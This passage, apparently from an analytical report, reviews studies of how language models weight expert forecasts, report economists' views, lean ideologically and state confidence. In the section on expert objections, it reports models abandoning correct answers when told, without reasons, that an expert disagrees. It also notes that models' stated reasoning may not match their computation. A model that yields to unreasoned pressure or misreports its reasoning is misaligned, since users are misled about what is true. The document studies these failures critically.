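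### A language model as the weighting method

A language model could also do the weighting itself. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) gave ECB survey forecasts to the language model Qwen, along with three quarters of past forecasts and outcomes. They instructed it to give more weight to experts who had been accurate, correct for experts' slowness in reacting to news, and take account of recent trends.

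For forecasts one year ahead, Qwen's percentage error was about 11 per cent lower than the plain average's. It was about 23 per cent lower for growth and 6 per cent lower for unemployment, but not significantly lower for inflation. This is almost the reverse of Genre and colleagues' results, in which inflation was the most promising case. For forecasts two years ahead, Qwen had no significant advantage overall. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, reduced the one-year error by about 8 per cent, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.092).

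The result for growth depends partly on how errors are measured. Percentage errors become very large when growth is close to zero, so a few weak quarters can dominate the comparison. When Ren and Wang measured errors in percentage points, Qwen's advantage for growth fell to about 12 per cent and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.088).

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from weighting. Ren and Wang removed the instructions one at a time, and each time the gain fell to between 3 and 4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The instructions about slow reactions and recent trends allowed Qwen to adjust the forecast as well as reweight the experts, much as Liu and Vasnev's correction does. When Ren and Wang asked Qwen for its reasoning, its output described lowering the weights of particular experts, but a model's explanation may not match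 the calculation that produced its forecast.

A more serious problem is that Qwen may have learned the answers in training. The prompt named the quarter to forecast, the outcomes went back to 1999, and Qwen's training data probably included articles about most of them. A model trained on articles about the 2009 recession could lower its forecast for 2009 without learning anything about the forecasters. Ren and Wang don't report a test for this. They could repeat the experiment with the dates removed, though a sharp fall in growth might still reveal the year. A better test would use only outcomes published after the model's training cutoff, but it would take years to collect many quarters.

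The timing of the inputs may also have helped Qwen. In one example, it combined forecasts for the last quarter of 1999 using the actual figure for the previous quarter, which the plain average did not use. If those were year-ahead forecasts, the experts made them before that figure existed.

### What fair weights would require

To weight named experts fairly, a model would need a complete, dated record of their forecasts, including the ones nobody quoted. The Philadelphia Fed's records are anonymous, so a model can study forecaster 421's forecasts but can't match them to an economist in the news. For named economists, it would have to rely on articles and interviews, where predictions are often vague and journalists are more likely to recall the successful ones. A model that had only Lawrence Summers's warning about inflation in 2021 would have very little basis for deciding how much weight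 to give him on the next recession.

The model would also have to compare experts on the same questions. Someone who skipped the surveys from 2020 to 2022 would avoid some of the hardest quarters to forecast in decades and could look better than a more skilful colleague who answered them all. The questions should resemble the new one in subject and forecast horizon.

Even when some experts have better records, the weights should stay close to equal until there is enough evidence to move them. For the ten invented recession forecasts, moving a quarter of the way from equal weights to double weights for the three pessimists would raise the average from 35 to about 37 per cent. A developer should choose the size of that step in advance and test it on later outcomes, because anyone who tries many rules on old data will nearly always find one that seems to work.

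For the minimum wage, Cooke's approach is more promising than waiting for a track record to build up. Economists could predict the results of finished but unpublished experiments, and a model could weight their views by how accurate those predictions were. The Social Science Prediction Platform already collects such forecasts. However, economists who are good at predicting the results of small experiments may be no better than others at predicting how a statewide minimum wage increase would affect jobs.

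## How accurately do models report what economists think?

A model that looks up a poll can copy the economists' views from it. When it answers from memory, or when nobody has polled economists on the exact question, the café owner depends on what the model learned in training. Several recent studies offer evidence about how accurate that knowledge is, though most asked models for their own opinions and compared those with somebody else's.

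### Fifteen models and 885 statements

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 language models 885 statements that the Clark Center had put to its US, European and finance panels between November 2011 and January 2026. They compared the models' answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each supplied three models, one older and two more recent.

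Gürdal and Torul told every model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to pick one of the panel's five answers, explain the choice in a sentence or two, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so each model gave one fixed answer to each statement. They used only one wording of the instruction, so they can't say how much a different one would have changed the results.

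An exact match means the model chose the economists' most common answer. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did so on 64.6 per cent of statements and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 63.6. Most of the others scored between 55 and 61 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored lowest, at 45.2 per cent, although the previous version, Grok 4, scored 59. Near-match rates, which also count answers one step away on the five-point scale, ranged from 78 to 97 per cent.

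Individual economists on the panels chose the modal vote 52 per cent of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than a typical panellist did. That doesn't mean the models know more economics, because an economist who dissents for a good reason counts as a miss, and a program that repeats the majority view would score 100 per cent.

The near-match rates are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because a program that answered "agree" to everything would be a near match whenever the most common vote was "strongly agree", "agree" or "uncertain". It would fail only on statements that the economists mostly rejected. Gürdal and Torul don't report how often this program would succeed, but more than four-fifths of the votes fell into those three categories.

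All 15 models did worse on statements about what governments *should* do than on statements of fact or cause, by 3 to 16 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul sorted the statements by keyword and found only 134 about policy recommendations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But one would expect models to do worse on these statements if recommendations depend partly on values that a model can't infer from the research.

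### A judgement is not a report

The models in this study were asked for their own opinions as economists, not for a report of what economists think. A model could correctly report that most economists reject a statement, yet agree with the statement when told to answer as an expert. An answer that differs from the majority view may therefore reflect a difference of opinion rather than a gap in knowledge.

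The design also affects how often models choose each answer. Gürdal and Torul point out that economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1 per cent of cases and the models in only 0.1 per cent. They suggest that developers have trained models to sound neutral. But their percentages for the economists are shares of all responses, including the 17.9 per cent in which a panellist had no opinion or abstained, an option the models did not have. The table below also gives the shares among actual votes.

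| Answer | Economists, all responses (%) | Economists, votes only (%) | Average of 15 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9 | – | – |

On this basis, ignoring strength of agreement, the models agreed with statements about as often as the economists did (60 per cent of cases for the models and 57 per cent for the economists). The models expressed less uncertainty and disagreed more.

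Comparing a model's single answer to each statement with economists' individual votes makes the model's extreme answers look even rarer. Suppose that on each of 100 statements 16 per cent of economists strongly agree, 41 per cent agree and the rest choose other answers. A model that always reported the most common vote correctly would answer "agree" all 100 times, even though 16 per cent of the votes were "strongly agree". In the Clark Center's poll on New York's building rules, more economists chose "agree" than "strongly agree", so a model that answered "strongly agree" would have been marked wrong. A test of whether models avoid strong answers would need to use statements on which "strongly agree" was the economists' most common vote.

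The same effect could explain why models rarely answer "uncertain". It is harder to explain why they disagree with statements so often, because picking the most common answer usually makes the less common ones rarer. Much of the excess disagreement comes from two developers' models. Grok 4.1 disagreed with 44 per cent of statements and DeepSeek Reasoner with 35 per cent, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each disagreed with about 16 per cent, close to the economists' rate. Models also differed greatly in how often they answered "uncertain", from fewer than 1 per cent of statements for Grok 4.1 to about a third for Sonnet 4.6.

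Gürdal and Torul looked for stronger opinions in the models' explanations. For each statement, Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications, one for each possible answer, and a program measured how close in meaning each model's explanation was to each sample. "Strongly agree" received an average weight of 22 per cent, which Gürdal and Torul interpreted as conviction that did not show in the models' votes. But "strongly disagree" also received 14 per cent, nearly four times its share of the economists' votes. When they used the measure to infer each model's answer, the match with the modal vote fell to between 28 and 38 per cent. The measure may be adding noise rather than uncovering hidden views, because a justification for "agree" may read almost the same as one for "strongly agree".

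Asking a model directly for the distribution of views can give quite different results. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had models predict a group's answers to opinion surveys in two ways. They first told a model to answer as a typical member of the group and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then asked it what percentage of the group would choose each one. Across three models, the most likely option differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey, which polls the public in dozens of countries.

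The percentages the models wrote were much closer to the real spread of opinion than the probabilities behind their own answers, which were concentrated on one or two options. The written percentages were slightly too even. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the option that most people chose. If this carries over to economists, a developer who wants a model to report the spread of opinion should have it estimate the share holding each view, but this may not make it better at reporting the majority view.

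Liu and colleagues also found that such estimates can score well without reflecting any knowledge of people's opinions. One model's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than in all but one other country, though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians were divided almost evenly among the options, so giving every option the same percentage would also have scored well. Uninformed estimates could score well on contested economic questions for the same reason.

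### New questions or divided economists?

Models matched the panels less often on statements from after 2019, and least often on those from 2024 and 2025. One possible explanation is old training data, which Gürdal and Torul tested with a regression that estimates how much of the models' error is associated with the year of a poll and how much with other features. They measured error as the average distance between the models' answers and the most common vote, in steps on the five-point scale.

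Considered alone, each later year added about 0.007 steps of error, or 0.1 steps between 2011 and 2025. Accounting for the standard deviation of the economists' votes and the share who were uncertain shrank the effect of the year by 74 per cent, and it was no longer statistically significant. Error rose with both measures. By these estimates, models would be about 0.3 steps further off on retaliatory tariffs, which split the European panel, than on New York's building rules. So a divided panel matters about three times as much as 14 years, although the regression explains less than a tenth of the variation in error.

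The café owner is therefore most likely to get a wrong answer on disputes like the minimum wage, even if they are decades old. But part of this result comes from the scoring. On retaliatory tariffs, "agree" beat "uncertain" by a single vote. A model that answered "uncertain" would have been marked wrong, but it would have been marked right if one panellist had switched from "agree" to "uncertain". When economists are divided, the most common vote is nearly a matter of chance, and a model couldn't predict it reliably however much it knew. Comparing the model's answer with the whole distribution of votes would avoid this problem.

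A second test was whether a model's errors jump at its training cutoff, as they should if it relies on having read the poll results or articles about them. Only two models had been out long enough for a useful number of polls after the cutoff. Error jumped by 0.21 steps for Gemini 1.5 Pro (p = 0.028) and fell by 0.05 for Claude 3 Haiku, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.66).

Gürdal and Torul describe this as a difference between the two developers' designs, but they warn that Haiku's result doesn't prove it can handle new questions. The difference between the models is also unproven, because a rough calculation from the two p-values, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for it. Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

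It is fine for a model to report economists' views from a poll in its training data, provided it gives the poll's date. The risk is that it will answer in the same tone when there is no such poll. The study can't show how models would do with a search engine, which would have found the Clark Center's own page for most of these statements.

### Fifteen models are not fifteen economists

Models agree with each other more often than economists do, which matters because a user might ask several models the same question and feel reassured if they agree. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 69 per cent of the statements, while pairs of economists did so on 39 per cent. On the third of statements that divided economists most, pairs of models agreed 61 per cent of the time and pairs of economists 31 per cent. Models from different developers agreed 69 per cent of the time, almost as often as models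 from the same developer, which agreed 71 per cent of the time.

High agreement between models is a problem when they agree on the wrong answer, but not in itself, since two models that both reported the majority view perfectly would always agree. The study's figures show that models often agree on the wrong answer. The 15 models matched the economists' most common vote 58 per cent of the time on average, so a typical pair can't both have matched it on more than 58 per cent of statements, yet a typical pair agreed with each other on 69 per cent. On at least 11 per cent of statements, then, both models chose the same answer and it wasn't the economists' most common one.

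Some of these shared errors are harmless, such as when two models answer "agree" where most economists strongly agreed. Others would mislead anyone who treated the second model's answer as an independent opinion. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no independent evidence if they only repeat what the guru says.

One could also tell a single model to play many different experts and count the answers. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, tested this using a long-running survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) by Duke University and the Federal Reserve. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as each real respondent, using a profile of the person's company and only information from before the survey. The test covered 6,075 responses from 2002 to 2025, in which the CFOs rated their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100.

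The simulated CFOs' answers averaged 57, close to the real CFOs' average of 60, but the simulated CFOs disagreed with one another less than the real ones did. Within a given quarter, the standard deviation of their answers was about 25 per cent smaller.

The spread of the simulated answers depended heavily on the information the model had about each person. It was 90 per cent of the real spread when the prompt included the CFO's own earlier answers, but only 26 per cent for first-time respondents. Job title, industry and company sales seem to be of very little use to a model in predicting who is habitually pessimistic.

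A developer who checked only the figures for all quarters pooled together could easily overlook the missing disagreement among CFOs. The pooled standard deviation was 16.2 for the simulated answers and 17.6 for the real ones. These are close because the simulated averages varied more from quarter to quarter than the real ones did, which made up for most of the missing disagreement within each quarter.

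Graham and colleagues mention similar evidence for professional forecasters. When Hansen and co-authors (2025) simulated members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the simulated forecasts were visibly closer together than the real ones for most quarters and variables. That survey is anonymous, so they couldn't give the model each person's past answers. The Clark Center publishes its panellists' votes by name, so a model could be given their past votes when it estimates how they would vote on a new statement. Without those votes, a simulated panel would probably make economists look more united than they are.

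Models can make other errors when they simulate members of the public. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), 26 per cent of real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but three models almost never predicted that answer. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree, but 70 per cent did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 per cent would disagree, about eight times the true share. A developer therefore can't correct simulated polls by applying the same adjustment to every model. A prompt that predicts more individuals' answers correctly can also make the overall distribution less accurate.

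### Which economists do models side with?

A model's errors in reporting economists' views could be random or biased towards one side. Gürdal and Torul looked for bias by checking whether each model's answers matched some economists' votes more often than others' on the same statement.

Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than they matched other panellists, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. The models also tended to match "Freshwater" economists, who belong to the market-oriented tradition associated with Chicago, near the Great Lakes. The study put panellists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution in this group and compared them with "Saltwater" economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, near the coasts, who tend to see more room for government. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Freshwater economists 3.8 points more often, and Saltwater economists 1.9 points more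 often, than it matched panellists who were in neither group and had no Nobel prize. For GPT-5.2, the two differences were practically equal.

Gürdal and Torul call this a Freshwater bias in 13 of 15 models, but that count compares Freshwater economists with panellists who belong to neither group. The Freshwater premium exceeded the Saltwater premium in only ten models. If each model had been equally likely to lean either way, ten or more would have leaned Freshwater about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this figure suggests because the models agree with one another so much.

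Differences in abstention rates may also explain the premiums. The comparison uses all 45,983 responses, which appear to include the 17.9 per cent without a vote, and a model can't match an economist who abstained. If a model matches 40 per cent of the votes cast by every group of economists, a group that abstains five percentage points less often than the others would still show a two-point premium. Gürdal and Torul could check this by dropping the abstentions.

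The second test suggested the opposite. Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers in the style of three well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 statements where the imitation Acemoglu and the imitation Cochrane were at least two steps apart, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to the imitation Acemoglu's. But the economists didn't write these answers themselves, and if Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated Cochrane's views, any moderate answer would look closer to Acemoglu's. Across all the statements, the models' average distances from the two imitations were nearly equal, at 1.10 for Acemoglu and 1.16 for Cochrane. A simpler comparison with real votes found that eight of the 15 models voted most like Raj Chetty of Harvard, who belongs to the Saltwater group.

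### Are models better at one side's evidence?

A model can agree with particular economists and still get the research wrong. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models against findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. A language model extracted each paper's causal findings, and other models filtered out the doubtful ones, leaving 10,490. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved about 87 per cent of the findings in it that had passed the filter. The model being tested reads a description of a study's setting and predicts whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed results.

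The best models predicted about 84 per cent of results correctly. But averaged over the benchmark's tasks, models identified only 19 per cent of findings of no significant effect, compared with 78 per cent of positive effects and 64 per cent of negative ones. This is a serious weakness for questions about the minimum wage, because several of the best-known studies found little or no job loss, and a model that predicts an effect for every policy would misdescribe them.

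Models answered less accurately when Lee and colleagues gave them a related finding that pointed in a different direction from the right answer. They were correct 44 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the finding. A model that searches the web and finds one study of a minimum wage rise in another state may assume the result also holds in the café owner's state.

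*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* used the same findings to test for political bias. It selected the 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, then kept the 878 in which one side was right. Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. Commercial models averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy on those findings and 64.1 per cent on those favouring markets. The gap was larger for open models, which anyone can download, at about 14 points.

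The gap was 20 points for health care and only one point for trade. It remained when the researchers compared findings of similar difficulty and when they reworded the instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured markets. The most recent models generally leaned less towards intervention than earlier ones.

A model with no political preference could produce much the same gap. The evidence favoured intervention in 57.7 per cent of the 878 findings, and a model may have learned how such studies usually turn out. If it had learned 37 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57 per cent of the time, it would be right on 73 per cent of the findings that favour intervention (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.57) and 64 per cent of the others (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.43), almost exactly the commercial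 models' averages.

This sketch leaves out the answers "no effect" and "mixed", and it doesn't rule out a real bias. For two of the open models, the gap widened after the developer trained them to follow instructions, which suggests that something besides the published record contributes to it. It is also unclear whether the published record is a fair guide to the truth, since journals may be more willing to publish some results than others. The labels "interventionist" and "market" also came from language models. Whatever causes the gap, a model will be wrong more often about a study whose result goes against the usual pattern.

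### What models want from a policy

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, studied which goals models favour. He told GPT-4o mini that it was, for example, a finance minister considering a stimulus package, and gave it a high or low staff forecast for each of seven outcomes, such as unemployment, inflation and public debt. With five policies, this made 640 combinations, and the model scored each one 100 times from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt).

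High unemployment reduced the average score by 16 points, greater inequality and environmental harm by 14 each, high debt by 9, and high inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin tested four other models on the stimulus package alone, and they also reacted most strongly to unemployment. He concluded that models lean to the left.

The weights depend on how large a change each forecast described. Inflation rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the high forecast, while growth was 2 percentage points above the baseline in one forecast and half a point above it in the other, so even the "low" growth forecast was good news. In a December 2025 revision of the paper, Chupilkin reports that most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low debt. Reports should therefore not repeat the first version's finding about growth. Many economists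 of all political views would also put jobs and growth ahead of debt, and Chupilkin didn't ask any economists for comparison.

These studies measure different things, so their findings can be consistent even though they seem to place the same kind of model on the right, on the left and in between. For example, a model asked about the minimum wage could vote with a Chicago economist that a large increase eliminates some jobs, but explain its vote with an argument about employers' power over wages that an MIT economist might use. The same model could correctly recall more of the studies that found no job losses than of those that did, and still recommend the increase because it gives more weight to inequality than to employment.

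The labels are also imprecise, since the market-versus-government scale that Kozlowski and Van Gunten identified explains only a small part of how panellists vote. On most statements, agreeing with a Freshwater economist is not evidence of a political leaning. To learn whether a model misreports economists' views in one direction, a researcher would have to ask it what share of economists hold each view, then check whether its errors favour one side on questions closely related to that scale.

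### When an expert or a sceptic objects

A model may report economists' views correctly at first and then change its answer when someone objects, as the café owner might by saying, "My brother-in-law is an economist and he says you're wrong." Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested something similar with 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage that settled the answer. After a model answered, they told it, without giving a reason, that another assistant disagreed or that an assistant specialising in the field did.

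GPT-4o mini abandoned 10 per cent of its correct answers when the objection was anonymous and 17 per cent when it came from an expert. Four of the five main models changed their answers more often when the objection carried the expert label. Disagreement from an expert reduced the accuracy of all five, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points, but the label didn't cause the drop in two of them, because an anonymous objection reduced their accuracy at least as much.

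Changing an answer can improve it, but a model that is usually right has more to lose than to gain. If a model has answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and an objection leads it to correct three of its ten wrong answers, it comes out ahead only if it changes fewer than three of the 90 right ones. It has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and none of the five models was selective enough to benefit. Newer models did better. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 lost no accuracy, and when both sources gave the same argument, the expert label raised the rate of changed answers by only about 2 percentage points across four recent models, compared with about 5 in three older ones.

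One expert's opinion should hardly change a report of what economists think. If a Nobel laureate on a panel of 41 changes sides, the share in favour moves by 2.4 percentage points. A model that drops "most economists agree" because one eminent economist objects has confused who is right with how many people hold a view. Tang and Lin didn't test economics or reports of surveys, so we can't say how often models make this mistake.

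A user's doubts could also push a model into false balance, where it presents a settled question as unresolved. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models for this, using questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate change, Meta's Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Alibaba's Qwen softened its tone but held its position, and Mistral's model barely reacted.

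This steadiness didn't extend to every topic. Llama's rebuttals of myths about vaccines became weaker when the user was sceptical. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five rounds, its statements of basic facts became weaker, but its rebuttals of myths became firmer. Cheon mostly measured how often certain kinds of phrase appeared, so the results are better evidence of how models worded their answers than of how well they argued.

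A further difficulty in economics is that there is less of a consensus on many questions. A model is right to restate economists' broad agreement when a user doubts that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules for cars. But if it responded the same way to a user who doubted that the minimum wage reduces employment, it would be defending a consensus that doesn't exist, since the panel was divided on that question.

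## Are models too sure of themselves on economic questions?

A model that misreports economists' views does less harm if users can tell that it might be wrong. If the café owner reads, "I'm 80 per cent sure that most economists agree," the number helps only if the model is well calibrated.

Gürdal and Torul asked their 15 models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, the scale that Clark Center panellists use. The models averaged 7.5 and the economists 5.8. Among the developers' flagship models, average confidence ranged from 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4 for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 matched the economists' most common answer less often than any other model.

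The instructions may have raised these ratings by telling each model that it was an expert academic economist. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three older models science questions and varied the role the models were told to play. The models reported more confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", though their accuracy was similar.

### Expected calibration error

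A higher average doesn't prove that models are overconfident, since they also matched the most common vote more often than the typical economist did. Gürdal and Torul therefore treated a rating of 7 as a 70 per cent chance of matching that vote, and calculated each model's **expected calibration error** (ECE). This sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, so that bins with more answers count for more:

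ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here is an invented speaker who gives 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points underconfident |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | none |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30 points overconfident |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.20. A perfectly calibrated speaker would score 0.

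The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If we put all 100 answers into one bin, average confidence is 60 per cent and accuracy is 56 per cent, so the ECE falls to 0.04.

The table below shows Gürdal and Torul's results for the economists and five of the models. The last column is average confidence minus the match rate.

| | Average confidence (%) | Matched the most common vote (%) | ECE | Overconfidence (points) |
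|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 0.061 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 0.101 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4 | 61.2 | 0.192 | 19.2 |
| Economists | 57.8 | 52.4 | 0.218 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 56.8 | 0.232 | 23.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 0.391 | 38.9 |

### Better calibrated and more overconfident

Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the economists, but 14 of the 15 were more overconfident on average than the economists. This is possible because ECE also counts underconfidence as error. The invented speaker has an ECE of 0.20 but is only four points overconfident on average, because underconfidence in the low bins offsets much of the overconfidence in the high bins. Someone who was 10 points overconfident in every bin would have a lower ECE, 0.10, but would be more overconfident on average, by 10 points instead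 of four.

The economists resemble the invented speaker. Their ECE of 0.218 and their average overconfidence imply that about 0.136 of the ECE came from bins where they were overconfident and 0.082 from bins where they were underconfident. For nine of the models, the ECE and average overconfidence differ by less than 0.005, so nearly all of their calibration error came from overconfidence.

Gürdal and Torul offer a different explanation, which is that models are well calibrated on settled questions and badly calibrated on contested ones, and that the settled questions dominate the average. To examine the effect of difficulty, they divided the questions into three equal groups by how much the economists disagreed. They reported how strongly a model's confidence predicted whether it would match the most common vote, but not the ECE for each group.

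On the most contested third of questions, a 10-point rise in Grok 4's stated confidence was associated with a rise of about 16 points in its match rate. The increase was 11 or 12 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but close to zero for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the most settled third, most models' confidence predicted almost nothing about their match rate. So for some models, confidence was most informative on the questions where Gürdal and Torul say calibration is worst.

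That doesn't refute their explanation, because confidence can be informative and still far too high. A model might state 70 per cent confidence when it is right 40 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent when it is right 60 per cent of the time. It is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right, but it is 30 points overconfident at both levels. Another of their analyses, which sorted the questions into 26 topics, gives the explanation some support. In some of the most contested topics, the models matched the most common vote on fewer than 40 per cent of questions but stayed highly confident. Reporting the ECE for each third would settle whether the explanation is right.

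All the flagship models were less confident when economists were more divided, though some only slightly. The standard deviation of the economists' votes, on a five-point scale, was about 0.22 points higher for retaliatory tariffs than for New York's building rules. Gürdal and Torul estimate that a difference of that size would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence by about five percentage points and Grok 4.1's by less than two.

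A low ECE can also be of little use, because a model can be well calibrated while giving the same rating every time, like a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of recessions every January. Claude 3 Haiku came fairly close to doing this. Its ratings varied about as much as if it had used two numbers equally often, while the economists' ratings varied as if they had used nine.

The Brier scores show the same weakness. GPT-5.2 had the best score of the 15 models, at 0.238. If it had stated its overall match rate, 63.6 per cent, as its confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.636 × 0.364, or about 0.231, which is slightly better. The other 14 models and the economists would also have scored better by always stating their own match rates. The models couldn't have known these rates in advance, but a developer could measure them. On this test, telling users the model's overall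 match rate would have been more accurate than telling them its confidence in each answer.

### Who counts as right?

These figures count any departure from the most common vote as a mistake, so an economist who confidently and correctly disagrees with the majority counts as overconfident. Suppose the panel had voted in early 2021 on whether inflation would soon rise far above 2 per cent, and most members had disagreed. A panellist who agreed with a confidence of 9 would have been recorded as wrong and badly overconfident, and that record would not have changed after inflation rose. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge in a footnote that their measure does not separate agreeing with the dominant view from being correct.

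A divided panel also cannot score well on this measure, because the economists' "accuracy" on any question is the share of voters who chose the most common answer. That share was 61 per cent for New York's building rules (25 of 41) and 37 per cent for retaliatory tariffs (13 of 35). The measure therefore counts 63 per cent of those who voted on tariffs as wrong, however much they knew about the subject.

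Even the 61 per cent is too low in one sense, because the 14 panellists who *strongly* agreed about New York count as wrong alongside the one who disagreed. This may help explain why economists matched the most common vote most often when they reported moderate confidence, and less often when they were very sure. Gürdal and Torul think the most confident economists tend to hold minority views. Some probably do, but people who are very sure also have more reason to choose "strongly agree", which counts as wrong whenever "agree" is the most common vote.

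Nobody asked the panellists or the models how likely they were to match the most common vote. A panellist who gives a confidence of 6 may mean "I know this literature fairly well", which is hard to convert into a percentage. The comparison between models and economists is therefore weak evidence about which is better calibrated. The comparison among models is more useful, because they all had the same instructions, and a model that reports a confidence of 8.4 but matches the most common vote less than half the time gives users a poor idea of what most economists think.

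### Confidence on harder questions

Tests with known answers avoid this problem. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues published their research plan in advance, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, reading, logic and other tasks. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent accurate. They were overconfident on the logic questions but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

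Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They gave the models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. The models were overconfident at the one-year margin, where their average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. They were underconfident at the 20-year margin, where they stated 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

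The life-table task is like a recession forecast in that even a perfect answer leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the hard-easy effect carries over to economic questions, a model will be most overconfident on the ones that divide economists. The effect could also explain a model's low overall ECE, since underconfidence on settled questions can cancel out overconfidence on contested ones when both fall into the same bin.

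Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score was worse at its lowest reasoning setting (0.141) than at the standard (0.117) or high (0.121) setting. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

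Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on *ConfidenceBench*, at 0.103, slightly ahead of a human volunteer with internet access at 0.105. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was 19 points overconfident on the Clark Center's statements. To find out whether a model's confidence about economists' views is reliable, a developer has to test it on questions about those views.

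### Numbers, wording and repeated answers

The café owner will seldom see a confidence rating and must usually judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "economists generally agree" or "it is likely that". Researchers can also repeat a question and measure how often the answer changes. If a model answers "agree" in seven of ten attempts, they can take its confidence in that answer to be 70 per cent. These signals can conflict. A model may write "economists agree" without qualification, rate its confidence at 6 out of 10, and give a different answer the next time.

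Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability that the model assigned internally to each option was the best calibrated, but users rarely see it. Consistency across repeated answers came second, the wording of the answer third, and the model's stated numerical confidence last. Michael and colleagues found stated numbers slightly better than internal probabilities in three models. But those models had reasoned in writing first, and a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will assign C a very high probability whether or not C is right.

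Readers also interpret the same wording differently. Terranova and colleagues asked people to judge how sure an AI was from sentences with varying degrees of hedging. English speakers gave ranges that were 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers saw less certainty in the most confident sentences than speakers of the other six languages did. Models may also hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models tended to prioritise sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty.

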